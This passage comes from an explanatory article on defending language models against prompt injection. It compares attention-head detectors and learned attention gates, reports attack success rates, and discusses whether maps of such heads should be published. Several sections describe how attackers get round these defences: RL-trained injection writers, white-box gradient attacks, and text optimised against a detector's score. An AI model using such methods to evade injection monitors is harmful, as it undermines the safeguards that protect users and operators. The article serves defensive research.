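Gupta and Tembey adapted the detectors to a common format, so their comparison doesn't show how each would perform in its original form. They also strengthened some failed attacks by adding text until the attacks succeeded. On Gemma, 234 of the 569 successful attacks contained these additions, and a detector could be reacting to their wording. This is less of a concern on Qwen, where only 53 of 800 contained them.

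Attention Tracker's strong results also need not conflict with its failure on AgentDojo. Gupta and Tembey clearly marked the boundary between task and data in every prompt, and their harmless prompts had the same layout. That boundary is less clear in a longer conversation with several tool outputs, and the length of the data varies more.

### Gates on attention heads

If following an injection depends on certain heads attending to the data, a developer could restrict what those heads attend to. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with learned gates. It labels every token as trusted, untrusted or part of the formatting. The system prompt and the user's messages are usually trusted, while tool outputs are untrusted. Each head has a gate between 0 and 1 for each combination of labels. The gate multiplies the head's attention weights before they are rescaled to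 sum to 1.

In the earlier example, after the injection, a head gave 0.08 of its attention to the instruction, 0.32 to the data and 0.60 to the formatting. A gate of 0.1 on the data, with the others fully open, changes these to 0.08, 0.032 and 0.60, which rescale to 0.11, 0.04 and 0.84. The head's focus score rises from 0.20 to 0.71, although most of its attention goes to formatting.

Training adjusts only the gates, which number 46,080 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 and 18,432 in GPT-OSS-20B. Shilov and colleagues then trained another language model to write injections, rewarding it when an attack worked. The strongest attacker trained this way succeeded 97% of the time against unprotected GPT-OSS-20B, 85% against a version protected by fine-tuning, and 10% against the version with gates. For Llama, the figures were 99%, 82% and 1%.

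White-box attackers, who can use the model's gradients, did better. The gate did not stop them, but they needed about three times as much computation to succeed in half of the cases against the gated GPT-OSS-20B as against the unprotected model.

The gates have to treat heads differently to work well. At one setting that reduced every head's attention to untrusted text by the same amount, GPT-OSS-20B completed 60.8% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, but 11.1% of the attacks succeeded. With learned gates, it completed 59.6% of the tasks, and only 1.1% of the attacks succeeded. The learned gates increased some heads' attention to untrusted text. With only the gates on these heads active, the model warned users about injected instructions in 28.2% of cases, compared with 11.0% without any gates. With all the gates active, it warned them in only 3.1% of cases, so the full defence makes the model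 less likely to report an injection as well as less likely to follow it.

The gates can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks. On AgentDyn, another benchmark for agents, they reduced Llama's success rate on these tasks from 33.7% to 18.3%. And they work only if someone labels the sources correctly, which is difficult when a user wants the model to follow instructions from a web page, such as a guide to installing software.

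The largest changes in Llama's gates are in layers 15 to 40 of 80, with another group near layers 70 to 80. In GPT-OSS-20B, the changes are spread more evenly. A defence can therefore act in much lower layers than those where Wen and colleagues found patching effective. This makes sense if heads in the lower and middle layers bring the injected instruction to later positions, and its effect on the answer becomes visible only in higher layers.

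### Do injections use the heads for recall or reasoning?

None of the detection studies described above, including *BASIS* and *Heads of Security*, tests whether the heads that respond to injections are the same ones a model uses for recall or reasoning. It is unclear whether anyone has tested this.

The heads that pass on injected instructions seem likely to overlap partly with those used for in-context retrieval, since a model that summarises a web page also has to read any injection in it. The results with uniform gates support this, because reducing all heads' attention to the data much further also made the model worse at its tasks. But on AgentDojo the learned gates blocked most injections with little loss of performance, so the two sets of heads can't be identical. *Causal Head Gating*, a 2025 study that Shilov and colleagues cite, found a set of heads for following instructions that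 researchers could disable while largely preserving other abilities.

In the researchers' own benchmark test, GPT-OSS-20B with the gates scored 67.2% on MMLU-Pro after five solved examples, close to the unprotected model's 68.3%. However, the researchers marked the whole prompt as trusted. The gates change a head's attention only when they differ between the tokens it can read, so they had little effect in this test. The stable score shows that the defence is harmless on trusted text, but not that the heads it restricts play no part in recall or reasoning.

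Comparing lists of heads would be a start, but some overlap occurs by chance. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads. If a breach probe selected 200 of them and 5% of all heads (58) were retrieval heads, the two sets would share about 10 heads by chance, or about 20 if both lay entirely in the upper half of the layers. An experimenter would therefore have to compare the observed overlap with the overlap expected for heads chosen at random from the same layers.

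The next step would be to disable each set of heads and measure all the abilities. If disabling the breach heads made the model ignore injections but left recall, copying and reasoning intact, the breach heads would be largely separate from the heads those abilities use. If the model also ignored legitimate instructions, the breach heads would be heads for following instructions from any source, and defenders could not switch them off without making the assistant useless.

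### What would an attacker gain?

Researchers have published attacks that target attention heads identified by their role in reasoning. A published map could save such an attacker some work, for instance by narrowing down which weights to change. But anyone who can change the weights can also run the experiments that produce a map. Repeating Wen and colleagues' search on Qwen3-4B would be a small job, because the model has only 4 billion parameters and would need to generate about 3,000 short answers, one for each of the 84 successful attacks at each of the 36 layers.

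White-box text attacks often don't need a map. The attack on the gated GPT-OSS-20B used gradients through the whole model to search for text that made the attacker's desired output more probable. Those gradients reflect every head's contribution, so the attacker doesn't have to know which heads matter.

A map of the layers is even less useful to an attacker who can only send text to a closed model. Shilov and colleagues trained an attacker against GPT-5.6 Luna, which they could reach only through an online service. The attacker learned from whether its attempts worked, had no information about the model's layers, and succeeded in 36% of cases.

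Maps also transfer poorly between models. The best layer for patching ranged from 63% to 91% of the way up, the learned gates had different patterns in Llama and GPT-OSS-20B, and the positions of retrieval heads in different model families are almost unrelated. A map of an open model would therefore be an unreliable guide to a closed one. An attack text might still transfer, but the attacker can test that without knowing why it works.

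Precise knowledge of a detector helps an attacker more than knowing which layer it reads. Wen and colleagues halved their detector's success rate by optimising text against its score. In a similar test on Qwen3-8B, Qin and colleagues gave an attacker access to BASIS's scores. The share of attacks that both fooled the model and passed the defence rose from 0.6% to 24%, or 12 of 50. Other adaptive attacks in the same test failed completely. In both studies, the attacker could compute the detector's response to each attempt.

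Maps help defenders more directly than attackers. Defenders need to know which heads to monitor or restrict in the particular model they run, while keeping ordinary tasks working. An attacker needs only one text that succeeds and can ignore how the model processes it.

### Open or restricted publication

The strongest reason to publish this work is that other people can find its mistakes. Kawasaki and Lee could test Attention Tracker on agents because its code was public. They found that the code used a different formula from the original paper and, for some models, misplaced the boundary between instruction and data. They also disproved the claim that the detector works on any kind of data. If Hung and colleagues had kept the method secret, a company might have relied on it to protect an agent without knowing about these problems.

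Secrecy would also do little to stop attackers who have the weights, since they can repeat the experiments. It would mostly affect smaller companies that run open models and lack the staff to build their own defences. Shilov and colleagues released their code and trained models, so these companies can use the gates and others can try to break them.

The argument for restricting publication of maps is stronger for closed models. Outsiders can't run patching experiments on these models, so a detailed map published by the developer would show them something they could not easily find out. Even for open models, ready-made tools help people who could not have built them. Publication also can't be undone, so if a later discovery made it easier to turn a map into effective attack text, every map already published would become more useful to attackers.

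General findings about depth, methods for locating heads, and maps of open models give attackers little they could not obtain themselves, and other researchers need this information to check the results. The exact weights and thresholds of a detector that protects a live service, and attack texts that still work against it, are more dangerous to release and less useful to science. A developer can reasonably keep these private while giving independent testers access.

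Keeping a detector's details private should only be an extra layer of protection, because attackers may obtain them through a leak or approximate them by watching which messages the service rejects. Developers should therefore test a detector against an attacker who knows everything about it, as Wen and colleagues and Qin and colleagues did, and plan for that result.
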